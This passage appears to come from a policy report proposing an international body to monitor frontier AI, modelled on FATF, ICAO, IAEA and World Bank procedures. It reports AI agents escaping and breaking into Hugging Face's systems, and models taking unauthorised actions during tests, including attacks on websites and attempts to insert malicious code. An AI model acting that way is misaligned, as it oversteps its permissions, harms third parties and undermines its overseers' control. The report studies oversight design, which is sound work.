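ICAO staff can also raise a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline or another licence holder operate below the minimum international standards and this creates an immediate risk. The state gets a short time to act before ICAO makes the concern public. ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, found that the country's aviation authority had licensed airlines without proper checks, and published a red flag that June. It removed the flag in October 2017, after Thailand had begun recertifying its airlines. The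 public warning came five months after the audit, which is less time than FATF needs just to adopt a report. ICAO's members do not vote on the flag, so a state's allies cannot easily block it.

An AI body would benefit from a flag like ICAO's. If its staff learned that a regulator had let a developer release a model without the required tests, they could publish this within weeks, alongside the regulator's reply, and leave any listing to the members. Governments tolerate ICAO's flag partly because its subject is narrow and technical, although it can have real consequences, since the American aviation regulator restricts airlines from states that fall short of ICAO's standards.

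Continuous audit depends on invitations and expert staff, and both would be harder to secure for AI. ICAO has had to ask its Assembly to urge states not to postpone or cancel audits without a compelling reason. An aviation inspector can move to ICAO without a large pay cut, but someone able to judge a frontier developer's tests could earn several times as much working for the developer. Short secondments from national testing institutes would probably be the most realistic source of staff.

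### Inspectors on the premises

The IAEA also begins with a declaration, in which a state lists what nuclear material it has and where, but the agency then sends inspectors to check the material itself. They weigh and count it, compare the results with the operator's books, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They want to know whether enough has gone missing to make a weapon, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The work costs the agency roughly €150 million a year.

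For a long time, IAEA inspectors concentrated on material that countries had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly. IAEA members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. Even then the agency needed tips, as in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz.

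Parts of this would transfer to AI. Large data centres are as hard to hide as enrichment plants, and inspectors could count chips, read electricity meters and compare both with the operator's declaration. But uranium leaves traces that a swab can pick up years later, whereas a training run leaves none in the building once the operator has deleted the logs. A thief can also copy a model without anything going missing. AI inspectors would therefore depend much more than nuclear inspectors on records that machines make as events happen.

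Nobody has tried this across borders. As of 2026, no international inspector has the right to enter a frontier laboratory, and the American state laws that could support such an inspector rely on documents and audits.

### Records, chips and insiders

The most practical records are the ones that data-centre operators already keep to bill their customers. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, would take about 2.3 million chip-days on chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations per second. With 25,000 chips, that is about three months of work, which any operator would notice. Regulators under jurisdictional certification would already require operators to report customers doing such work, and the body could compare those reports with what developers declared.

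A frontier developer with its own data centres would again be reporting on itself. A customer could also divide a job among several operators so that each saw less than the threshold, though this makes training slower and harder. Mechanisms built into the chips to produce evidence would help with both problems, but most are not ready.

| Method | What it can show | Position in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
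| Billing and electricity records | How much computing a customer used, and when | Operators already keep them, but no international body collects them | An operator can falsify its own |
| Chip attestation | A signed statement of which chip is running and with what built-in software | Available in Nvidia's data-centre chips | Does not show how large the job was or what it was for |
| Location checks | The greatest possible distance between a chip and a trusted server | Technically simple | Too coarse to separate neighbouring countries |
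| Usage meters inside chips | A signed count of the work a chip has done | Research and prototypes | An owner with physical access may tamper with it |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether the declared data and code produced the declared model | Research, mainly on small models | Cannot reveal a run that nobody declared |

Location checks measure how long a chip takes to reply to a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the request and reply together take no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Ireland would show that a chip sold there is not in Singapore.

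The most ambitious idea is to replay parts of a model's training. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described a version of this in 2023. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and deposits digital fingerprints of them that it cannot alter afterwards. An inspector later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training between one saved copy and the next on trusted chips, and checks that the result matches the later copy.

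The inspector has to repeat only a small part of the training run. If the developer falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 random checks would catch at least one false interval about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). In a run of 1,000 intervals, that means repeating 6 per cent of the work, which would add about $6 million to a training run that cost $100 million. Someone also has to supply the trusted chips. Two runs on the same data seldom match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the inspector has to allow for small differences, but not ones large enough to conceal cheating. The checks also require access to the training data and code, which developers guard closely.

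Insiders can reveal things that meters don't record, such as a manager's order to skip a test or a result that never reached the regulator. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Neither provides a route to an international body. Whistleblowing costs governments very little, but the whistleblower can lose a career and, in a state laboratory, perhaps go to prison. The body should treat an insider's account as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because a disgruntled employee or a rival could invent one.

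Someone designing a monitoring body in 2027 could immediately use billing records, chip counts, tests of released models and whistleblowers. Its ratings should not depend on usage meters or replays until somebody has shown that they work on a frontier training run whose owner is trying to cheat.

### Protecting developers' secrets

Assessors in a mutual evaluation sign confidentiality agreements, and a country may redact parts of the documents it shows them. These protections are adequate for bank supervision. But in a frontier laboratory, one sentence about a training method could save a rival months of work, and an assessor would still know it after the evaluation.

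Inspectors leaking ideas they pick up at a laboratory is a bigger worry than inspectors copying its model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte, about eight million times the size of a 50-page inspection report (125 kilobytes). If inspectors work only on the laboratory's machines and leave with only a written report that both sides have read, they cannot take the model with them.

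Inspection by the home regulator, as in jurisdictional certification, prevents that leak. But a government that wants its developers to win has a motive to be lenient. The international body could check the regulator's files, but it would be judging an inspection it had not seen.

Argentina and Brazil, which had both been suspected of wanting nuclear weapons, have run a joint inspection agency since the early 1990s. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones, alongside the IAEA. Each country knows that the other would notice a cover-up, and each has reason to be discreet because its own facilities are inspected too. The United States and China might one day accept a similar exchange of inspectors, because both could lose from a leak. A country with no AI laboratories would lack that reason for discretion, though its inspectors would also have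 less use for what they learned.

Inspectors can also check compliance without seeing the equipment. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges in its enrichment plant at Resende and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, saying it was protecting its technology. The two sides reached a compromise that left most of the machinery hidden. The inspectors could accept this because their job was to track the uranium, and they could measure what went into the machines and what came out. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise lets a state cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers during a challenge inspection, if it finds another way to satisfy the inspectors.

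For AI, the equivalent is to test what a model does without examining how it was built. The inspectors would run their own tests on an unreleased model at the laboratory, with the regulator watching. They would take away only the scores and a list of breaches. The developer would see the tests and could train later models to pass them, so the body would need new tests for each visit.

Testing a model's behaviour cannot show whether a laboratory could contain an escaping agent or has protected its weights. The home regulator should inspect the laboratory's containment and security systems, accompanied by one or two observers from states that have no frontier developer. The observers would confirm that the inspection took place and say whether they agreed with its conclusion, without describing the systems. This is weaker than an IAEA inspection, but it is about the most that Washington or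 Beijing could be expected to consider.

### Reviewing models that change within months

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. If the body reviewed developers on FATF's timetable, the models in the country's first submission would be out of date, and probably off the market, by the time the plenary discussed them. Shortening the six-year cycle would help but not solve the problem, because a single evaluation takes more than a year.

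Regulators change more slowly than developers. A state that has no power to enter laboratories this year will probably still lack it next year, and FATF's method is good at establishing whether a state has such powers. The body could therefore review regulators on a long cycle, perhaps with a short check every second year on ICAO's model, and review developers in response to events. Besides incidents and the repeal of laws, a credible report from an insider or the release of a model without published tests should also trigger a review.

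Event reviews have to be quick and narrow. Under one possible timetable, the regulator would have 72 hours to report the facts, the staff would have ten days to decide whether to send a team, and the team would have until day 60 to publish a short finding on that event alone. Sending four people for ten days to each of 20 events a year would take 800 expert-days. Regular visits to 40 members on FATF's cycle would take about 430 to 640 a year. Event reviews would more than double the expert-days spent on visits, so the founders should budget for them from the start.

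They also discourage prompt reporting. Developer X, which reported its four incidents on time, would receive four visits, while Developer Y would receive none until outsiders exposed it. The staff could reduce this problem by closing promptly reported cases after a document review, unless the facts looked serious, and by choosing some releases for review at random. If they checked one release in five, a developer that skipped testing on four releases would have a 59 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8^4). A developer might take that risk once, but probably not every year.

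### Britain's access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest thing AI has to a permanent audit staff. The government founded it in 2023, and its budget is about £66 million a year, according to *ΗΠΑ*, on the Greek news site Reporter.gr. In August 2026 the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. A monitoring body would want to know about such behaviour before a model's release.

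The institute gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to the British testers, the first time it had left them out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

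Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and an official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

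Britain regained access to the latest AI models in October. Kanishka Narayan, its AI minister, announced that the institute was testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III for the conversations that led to the access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

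The interruption was short and may have been partial. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The American reason had some basis, since a model that is good at finding security holes is dangerous to anyone who has not yet closed them. Nobody had a legal duty to provide access. Britain is a close ally with experienced testers, yet a request from one White House office was apparently enough to stop them. American officials would hesitate less to refuse a body with Chinese members.

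A founding agreement can make a refusal slower and more embarrassing, but not impossible. Members could promise the body access to each frontier model before release and give the home state a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to examine it first. If the state still refused, the body would publish the refusal and rate the state's results on testing as low, following FATF's rule for countries that do not answer. The staff would have to determine whether the government or the company had refused, which outsiders could not do with confidence in the case of Mythos 5.1.

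The body could also get access to models through the countries where developers sell them. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it, wherever the developer is based. This route would cover most commercial models, but only after release. It would not cover a model that a developer offered only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Yet a monitor would most want to test the models that governments consider too dangerous to share.

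## Putting a party on a list and taking it off

A country that does badly in a FATF evaluation normally gets more than a year to improve before it can be put on the grey list, and it stays off the list if it improves enough. A monitoring body for AI could treat states in much the same way, but it would need a quicker procedure for developers and a way to act within days of a serious incident.

### FATF's route to the grey list

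FATF's International Co-operation Review Group handles every case that could end in a listing. Its four regional Joint Groups, with members from FATF and the regional bodies, study each country and propose what to do. Members must judge as independent experts, without instructions from their governments, and disclose conflicts of interest. The table follows the procedures that FATF published in October 2024.

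| Step | Who decides | What the country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Automatic once the plenary adopts ratings that meet one of the four tests | Contest the ratings before adoption |
| Observation period | The review group decides whether the country is a priority | Carry out the main actions that the evaluation recommended |
| Report on progress | The Joint Group rates each action | Submit evidence, and send written comments if the group is split |
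| Action plan | The Joint Group drafts it and the plenary adopts it | Negotiate the tasks and dates |
| Political commitment | The country's own government | Refuse, and risk the black list |
| Public statement | The plenary, by consensus | Ask friendly members to object |
| Progress reports | The Joint Group rates each task | Submit evidence, or ask to report more often |
| On-site visit | The review group, once the plan is complete | Show the visitors that the reforms work |
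| Removal | The plenary, by consensus | Keep up the reforms with its regional body |

The observation period normally lasts 12 months. A least developed country gets two years, with an update halfway through, unless the review group agrees that the risk is too high to wait. The Joint Group then rates each recommended action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If every action is at least largely addressed, meaning that only minor improvements remain, the country leaves the process without appearing on a list.

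A country can be listed with only a few actions left to complete. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) credited Kuwait with significant progress on "the vast majority" of the actions in its June 2024 evaluation. Three tasks remained, including more accurate records of who owns companies and more prosecutions over cash moved across borders. FATF grey-listed Kuwait in February 2026, 20 months after the evaluation. On the same day it listed Papua New Guinea, which had seven tasks left, 17 months after that country's evaluation.

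The political commitment is only partly voluntary, since a government that refuses to make it can end up on the black list. It still has some value, because FATF can hold a later government to it.

According to a FATF leaflet, the Joint Groups meet the countries under review three times a year. A country with no deadline approaching may report at every second plenary, while one that has missed most of its deadlines must report at every plenary. Once a country completes its action plan, at least five people visit it, normally for two days. They meet regulators, businesses and a minister to check that the reforms are in place and that the government means to continue them.

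### South Africa, 2021 to 2025

FATF published its evaluation of South Africa in October 2021, and the country had a year to improve. Its parliament passed two large amending laws in December 2022. FATF still grey-listed the country on 24 February 2023, because the new laws could not yet have produced the investigations and prosecutions it wanted to see. South Africa's action plan had 22 items.

Progress was slow at first, with FATF counting five items as addressed or largely addressed in February 2024 and eight in June, but the count reached 16 by October. On 21 February 2025 the plenary adopted a report from the Africa Joint Group that upgraded four more, bringing the total to 20, according to National Treasury's *Treasury on Financial Action Task Force progress update* (2025). The Treasury planned to finish the last two between March and June. These required investigations and prosecutions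 of complex money laundering and of terrorist financing, so legislation alone could not complete them.

In June 2025 FATF judged South Africa's plan substantially complete, and a team visited the country in late July. On 24 October the plenary removed South Africa from the list, together with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (FATF, 2025). The removal came 32 months after South Africa was listed and four years after FATF published its evaluation.

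A state with a weak AI regulator could expect a similar pace. It might pass a law in a few months, but it would then have to hire inspectors, carry out inspections and impose a penalty before an assessor could see results.

### From grey to black

About a year after a country makes its commitment, the review group can start assessing whether it has made enough progress. The country fails if it has not completed or largely completed most of its tasks by the agreed dates, or if it stops cooperating. The plenary can then blacklist it and ask other states to apply extra checks. If the failure continues, the plenary can call for countermeasures, such as banning new links with the country's banks.

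The reference to agreed dates is important because a rule without it would have allowed FATF to black-list South Africa after a year, when the country had completed only five of the 22 items in its plan. South Africa later completed them all.

Myanmar made its commitment in February 2020, a year before the army seized power, and its action plan expired in September 2021. In June 2022 FATF gave it until October to finish, NDTV reported. FATF then blacklisted Myanmar, with most of the tasks still undone, according to its *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026).

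FATF has twice postponed its deadline for considering countermeasures against Myanmar. A notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) in May repeated FATF's warning that it would consider them if Myanmar did not make further progress by June 2026. In June FATF moved the date to October, and in October it moved it to February 2027. FATF had some reason to be patient, because Myanmar had increased its confiscations and investigated more cases with other countries. But a government will not be very afraid of a deadline that has been postponed twice.

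A country can also move between degrees of black-listing, as Iran has. FATF suspended its call for countermeasures in June 2016, when Iran agreed to an action plan, and restored the call in full in February 2020, two years after the plan expired. Iran has since ratified two UN conventions, on organised crime and terrorist financing, but with reservations that FATF considers too broad.

### How the World Bank excludes firms

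Developers replace their models too quickly for a procedure that takes years. They also need more legal protection than states do, because a listed developer could lose customers overnight and has no seat in the plenary from which to defend itself.

The World Bank excludes firms from contracts it finances, usually for fraud or corruption. Its investigators take no part in the decision. They send their evidence to a separate official, the Suspension and Debarment Officer, who checks whether it shows that misconduct is more likely than not. If it does, the officer sends the firm a notice containing the accusations, the evidence and a proposed penalty. In most cases the firm cannot win new Bank-financed contracts from the day of the notice.

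The firm has 30 days to send the officer an explanation, and the officer may then reduce or withdraw the penalty. The firm has 90 days to appeal to the Sanctions Board, which is independent of the Bank's management. The Board considers the case from the beginning, can hold a hearing, and publishes its final decision. Most firms do not appeal, so the officer's proposed penalty takes effect.

The standard penalty excludes a firm for at least three years and until it meets the Bank's conditions. The main condition is usually a compliance programme that works. An integrity officer at the Bank looks for signs that staff use the programme, such as turning down suspicious business partners, and does not accept a written policy as proof.

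In 2013 the Bank excluded SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, and more than 100 of its affiliates for ten years over a bridge project in Bangladesh and a project in Cambodia. The company had agreed to the penalty in a settlement. The Bank released it in 2021, two years early, after the company met the conditions.

In 2017 a Canadian judge acquitted three men accused of planning bribes over the bridge, after rejecting the wiretap evidence against them. The Bank used a lower standard of proof than a criminal court and had other evidence, so both outcomes can be right. Still, a body that lists parties on a balance of probabilities will sometimes list an innocent one, which is a good reason to allow appeals.

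An AI body could adopt this procedure almost unchanged. A staff officer who had taken no part in the investigation would send the developer a notice naming the models concerned, and an appeal panel of outside experts would make the final decision. Governments should not vote on developers. If American delegates voted to list a Chinese company, or Chinese delegates voted to list an American one, buyers would assume the vote was about trade.

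A three-year minimum on the list is too long for AI, and one year would be enough. The developer could get off the list by testing every new model before launch during that year, reporting its incidents, and letting an outside auditor confirm both. If it launched no models in that time, it would stay on the list until it did, since the auditor would have nothing to examine.

Firms accept the World Bank's rules when they bid for its contracts. Developers have no such contract with an AI body, so member states would have to make accepting the procedure a condition of the licences they issue.

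### Acting in an emergency

FATF skips the observation period when a delegation nominates a country, so Pakistan went from nomination in February 2018 to the grey list in June, about a quarter of the usual time. Four months would still be slow if a dangerous AI model were in circulation.

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that the state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the breach to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

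On 25 February 1993 the Board gave North Korea a month to admit inspectors to two suspicious sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which adopted a resolution on 11 May.

The Board took much longer with Iran. The Natanz enrichment plant became public in August 2002, but the Board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005 and did not report it to the Council until February 2006. European governments were negotiating with Iran for much of that time. When the Board found Iran in breach again in June 2025, it put off reporting it to the Council. The IAEA's rules allow the Board to act quickly, but its members decide whether to do so.

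A referral can also result in no action. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in June 2011 over a suspected reactor, but the Council did not act because Russia and China were opposed. An AI body could refer its worst cases to the Council too, but the United States and China could each veto action there. The body should therefore complete and publish its own finding before any referral.

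The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is a useful test for any emergency procedure. FATF's grounds for nomination would fit it badly because they concern lasting weaknesses in a country's laws or cooperation. The break-in could have come from one bad decision inside one company, or it could have been a sign that nobody outside the company was checking its precautions. Only a review could establish which.

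Opening a review should therefore be much easier than listing a party. One incident should be enough if an AI system acted without permission on computers outside its developer's control, if someone stole the weights of a frontier model, or if a developer or regulator concealed a serious incident. The July break-in meets the first condition.

The review would cover OpenAI's precautions and how the American authorities oversaw them. Reviewers would examine whether any official knew about such experiments, how soon officials learned of the break-in, and what they then did. Hugging Face should be a witness, not a subject of the review, because some victims would keep quiet about attacks if they expected their own security to be graded.

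Evidence would have to come from both companies. OpenAI has the records of what its agents did and what its staff knew, and Hugging Face has its own server logs, which OpenAI cannot edit. OpenAI would prefer the escape to look unforeseeable and Hugging Face would prefer the attack to look unstoppable, so investigators could rely on the points where the two sets of records agree and would need to visit OpenAI to settle the rest. If the US government refused the visit, the body could publish the refusal along with what it had established from Hugging Face's evidence.

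The body's staff and any member state where a victim is based should be able to open such a review. An anonymous tip should lead to questions, but not to a review until somebody has confirmed part of the tip.

Under the 60-day timetable for event reviews, a finding on the July break-in would have been public by the end of September, but other companies running similar agents would need to know sooner. The staff could publish a notice within days, giving only the confirmed facts and recommended precautions, without assigning blame. The notice would lapse on day 60, when the finding replaced it.

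If the danger continued, for example because a developer kept running the agents that had escaped, the officer could put the developer on the list provisionally. The World Bank can similarly suspend a firm before its investigators have finished, for six months at first and a year at most. For AI, 60 days would be enough, provided a member of the appeal panel approved the decision and the developer had 72 hours to reply.

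### A timeline for State A and developer Y

State A, from the earlier worked example, met the test for referral. Its developer, Y, had released two untested models and hidden three incidents. Suppose assessors visited in November 2027 and the members meet every February, June and October. A's audit law takes effect in January 2030.

| Date | State A | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Members adopt the evaluation, and the observation period begins | The officer sends a notice about the two models and three incidents |
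| July 2028 | | Y sends its explanation |
| September 2028 | | Y appeals |
| January 2029 | | The panel upholds everything except one incident, for which the evidence came only from a competitor. Y goes on the list for at least a year |
| June 2029 | Observation ends. The regulator can now enter laboratories and has inspected X and Y | |
| October 2029 | Audits have not started, so members grey-list A with five tasks | |
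| January 2030 | The audit law takes effect | |
| February 2030 | First progress report, with one task complete | An auditor confirms that Y tested all its new models and reported its incidents. Y leaves the list |
| October 2030 | Three tasks complete | |
| February 2031 | All five tasks largely complete | |
| April 2031 | On-site visit | |
| June 2031 | Members remove A | |

A would spend 20 months on the grey list, the same as Algeria, which FATF listed in October 2024 and removed in June 2026. The whole process would take three years.

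Members listed A because of the start date of a law, and its government would say that it had done nearly everything in its first year. But A's parliament could have brought the date forward at any time during the observation period, and the threat of a listing should encourage that kind of decision.

October 2030 would also be the earliest A could move to the black list. It passes because it has done three of its five tasks on time. If it had completed only two and the deadlines for the others had expired, members could vote to black-list it.

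Y's case would end 16 months before A's, and both untested models would probably have left the market by then. The listing would still have been useful if Y tested the models that replaced them.

### Bad listings and bad removals

A country can leave a list by passing laws that it does not apply. The four countries that FATF grey-listed in 2026 had all been on the list before. Kuwait had left it in 2015, Papua New Guinea in 2016, and Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2018. Their earlier action plans mainly required laws and institutions, while the evaluations that followed also graded results. The relistings are partly due to a harder test rather than broken promises, but they suggest that the old plans left a lot undone.

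The final visit also takes little staff time, with five people for two days making ten expert-days, compared with 65 to 96 for the visit in a full evaluation. FATF relies on the Joint Group, which has already followed the country for years, and on the regional body afterwards. In October FATF's president, Giles Thomson, stressed that the four countries leaving the list would continue to work with their regional bodies, The Tribune reported.

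An AI body should write the tasks it sets for a listed state as results, for example that the regulator has inspected every frontier developer in two consecutive years. Inspectors should return at short notice within a year of the state's removal from the list. If the regulator's inspections have stopped, members could vote at their next meeting to relist the state without a new observation period. FATF can ask a country whose results have collapsed for a new report, but this depends on a delegation or the staff noticing.

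Some countries stay on the grey list for years. Syria and Yemen completed their action plans in 2014 but remain listed because war has prevented FATF's teams from visiting, according to Ratopati's *Nepal Remains on FATF Grey List, Needs to Address Strategic Deficiencies*. After 12 years, their listing is little evidence of their present controls. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021, and all its deadlines have passed.

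FATF's record is evidence against automatically escalating measures on countries that miss deadlines. In February 2026 FATF noted that Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco had missed all their deadlines, but all three finished their plans and left the list in October. A rule that black-listed late countries would have penalised them shortly before they finished.

An expiry date for entries would be worse, since a listed state would only have to wait. It would be better to vote on black-listing whenever a country has made no measurable progress for a year, and to publish the result. Vietnam could be such a case, because its plan is overdue and FATF has given it until February 2027 to show tangible improvements, according to The National Law Review. A state that has finished its plan but cannot host an on-site visit should move to a separate heading, "awaiting verification".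 For AI, the body could do much of that verification remotely, by testing released models and checking inspection records.

Friendly governments can keep a state off a list, as the members who opposed blacklisting Russia did. FATF's rules limit this at the earlier stages. If a Joint Group agrees on a proposal, only a consensus can change it. If the group is split and the bodies above it can't agree either, the existing position stands, so a country already under review stays under review. A friendly government can still block the listing itself, because every public statement needs consensus.

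A rival state's involvement can also damage trust in the listing process. India co-chaired the Joint Group that reviewed Pakistan, and in 2019 Pakistan asked FATF to replace India as co-chair. In 2021 India's foreign minister said that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. The remark gave Pakistan grounds to call the process political, although India could not keep it on the list permanently, and Pakistan left in October 2022.

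If listing a state took a two-thirds vote that excluded the accused state, no single ally could block it. Members should also vote by name and give reasons, so that a government that protects an ally has to defend its decision in public. To limit the influence of rivals, the body could draw each review team by lot from states that are neither allies of the country under review nor in open dispute with it. Removal should need only a simple majority once the team has confirmed that the plan is complete, because under consensus one hostile member could block even a fair team's proposal to remove a state.

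A party may also be listed without a proper chance to answer. FATF lets countries speak at many stages, from the first draft of the evaluation to the negotiation of the action plan, but they cannot appeal to anyone outside the membership. After the plenary adopts a report, a quality check starts only if two parties other than the country itself raise the same specific concern. When a country from another region is nominated, FATF promises it time to explain itself only if it is represented in the review group.

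Courts have struck down some sanctions listings because the people named had no hearing, and a company on an AI list would probably make the same argument. Adopting the World Bank's model would address most of this objection for developers. States should also have a right of appeal, limited to whether the assessors got the facts right and followed the procedure. If an appeal could reopen the members' judgment, every listing would take another year.

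The appeal panel should have 90 days to decide, and a listing should not take effect before then except in an emergency. The body should publish the party's reply in the same document as the listing, because few buyers or regulators would look for it anywhere else.

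## What a listing does to the listed party

Like FATF, an AI body would depend on firms and foreign governments to treat a listed party differently. Its founders need to know why banks react to FATF's lists, how much damage a listing does, and whether anyone in the AI business has similar reasons to react.

### Why banks react

Governments require banks to identify their customers and check risky ones more closely, and they fine banks that fail to do so. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse put the fines for weak controls on money laundering at close to $2 billion in 2021. Standard Chartered, a British bank, had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. But regulators do not tell banks how to measure the risk of a customer in Panama, for example. A country is either on FATF's list or not, and a bank can enter that directly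 into its scoring software. Some banks then delay payments and charge more, and some stop serving the listed country altogether.

The software is also why publication matters even when everyone expects a listing. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) notes that many banks change a country's risk category only when FATF issues its official statement. The change can trigger extra checks and lower internal limits on the same day.

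### How much money stays away

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, contains the best-known estimate of this effect. It uses quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Investors also leave countries for reasons unrelated to FATF, such as a rise in American interest rates, so Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 possible control variables. They narrowed these down with lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts a listing, then controlled for every variable that either run kept.

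Grey-listing cuts capital inflows by an estimated 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. The estimate is quarterly, so a country with a GDP of $25 billion a quarter would receive about $1.9 billion less in that period. Only one in four emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

The estimated fall in inflows is less certain than its frequent use suggests. It drops to 4.8 per cent when the study counts only one quarter on either side of the listing and rises to 8.2 per cent when it counts four. Listings make up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. In a simpler comparison, Kida and Paetzold found that outflows also fell, by around 3 per cent of GDP, so the net loss was smaller. Inflows recovered after the initial drop.

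Lagarda and Verastegui got a much lower figure with newer data. They studied 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, up to 2024 and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million for the same country. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication. The two studies differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui wanted to isolate the effect of the listing itself from what investors had already learned during the evaluation. The losses were concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

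Some researchers find no effect. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks move money away from listed states, and found a fall of about 15 per cent in cross-border bank lending. Because of gaps in the data, her calculation included only ten listed countries. When other researchers repeated it with all 47, the fall shrank to about 2 per cent, which they could not distinguish from chance. They found no systematic effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid either. In interviews, people who supply banks with customer checks said that FATF's lists matter little, because banks screen against dozens of other lists and can buy detailed information on each client.

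Other work suggests the harm varies widely. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (2024) compares each black-listed country with a weighted mix of similar unlisted ones, and finds lower GDP per head in about a third of the countries studied. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports negative correlations mainly between 2008 and 2015, and some positive ones later. It also describes how businesses, campaigners and governments have warned of economic damage to win support for reform, and how for many years the evidence for these warnings was largely anecdotal.

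A listing probably reduces inflows in an emerging economy that relies on foreign banks, by an amount nearer to Lagarda and Verastegui's figure than to 7.6 per cent. For many other countries, the fear of harm may matter more than the harm itself. That fear is less useful for AI compliance, because the governments of the United States and China have plenty of economists who could work out what a listing would cost.

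### Laws passed under pressure

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. According to Morse, about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. FATF issued the first list of the current kind in February 2010. Almost every listed country passed such a law within five years of being listed, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Listed countries were eight times more likely to pass one, though they started with the weakest laws. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than many listed countries.

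Part of this effect does not depend on banks, because the action plan may require a country to pass the law before it can leave the list. But Morse also found that countries where cross-border banking matters most complied fastest, which fits her argument that banks supply the pressure. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending barely reacted to the grey-listing and fell sharply only when FATF threatened a worse listing. Companies that handle remittances from Filipinos abroad then lobbied for reform. An AI body's grey list may likewise do little unless a black list is a believable next step.

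It is much less clear whether the laws reduced crime. Morse said that terrorist attacks became fewer and less deadly after countries passed the laws, but that she could not show the laws were the cause. There is no good measure of money laundering.

### Banks that withdraw more than FATF asks

FATF does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and its grey-list statement says its standards "do not envisage derisking", which means cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks derisk anyway, because they, not FATF, pay the fines. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from a small country and estimates a 1 in 200 chance each year of a $500 million fine over a customer there. The expected fine is $2.5 million a year, so the bank is better off leaving, even if most of its customers there are honest.

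Poor countries suffer most of the harm. Morse said that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each, which can charge more. For a time, no international bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Listing is only one cause of these withdrawals, since banks were also adjusting to tighter capital rules after the financial crisis. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse 2020) links those rules to a loss of trade finance in weaker economies, which was also unintended. *Financial Integrity and Financial Inclusion* (2024) adds that when banks refuse service wholesale, payments move underground, where investigators can see less.

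The damage also outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows came back after FATF delisted a country, probably because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

FATF began a review of the problem in 2021. Its *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) acknowledged that de-risking and financial exclusion persisted despite changes to the standards in 2012 and 2016. FATF revised its Recommendation on non-profit organisations in 2023 (FATF's *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*). It has since updated its guidance on serving people who lack identity documents, with examples from countries including Sweden and Singapore (The Paypers' *FATF updates guidance on financial inclusion and AML measures*).

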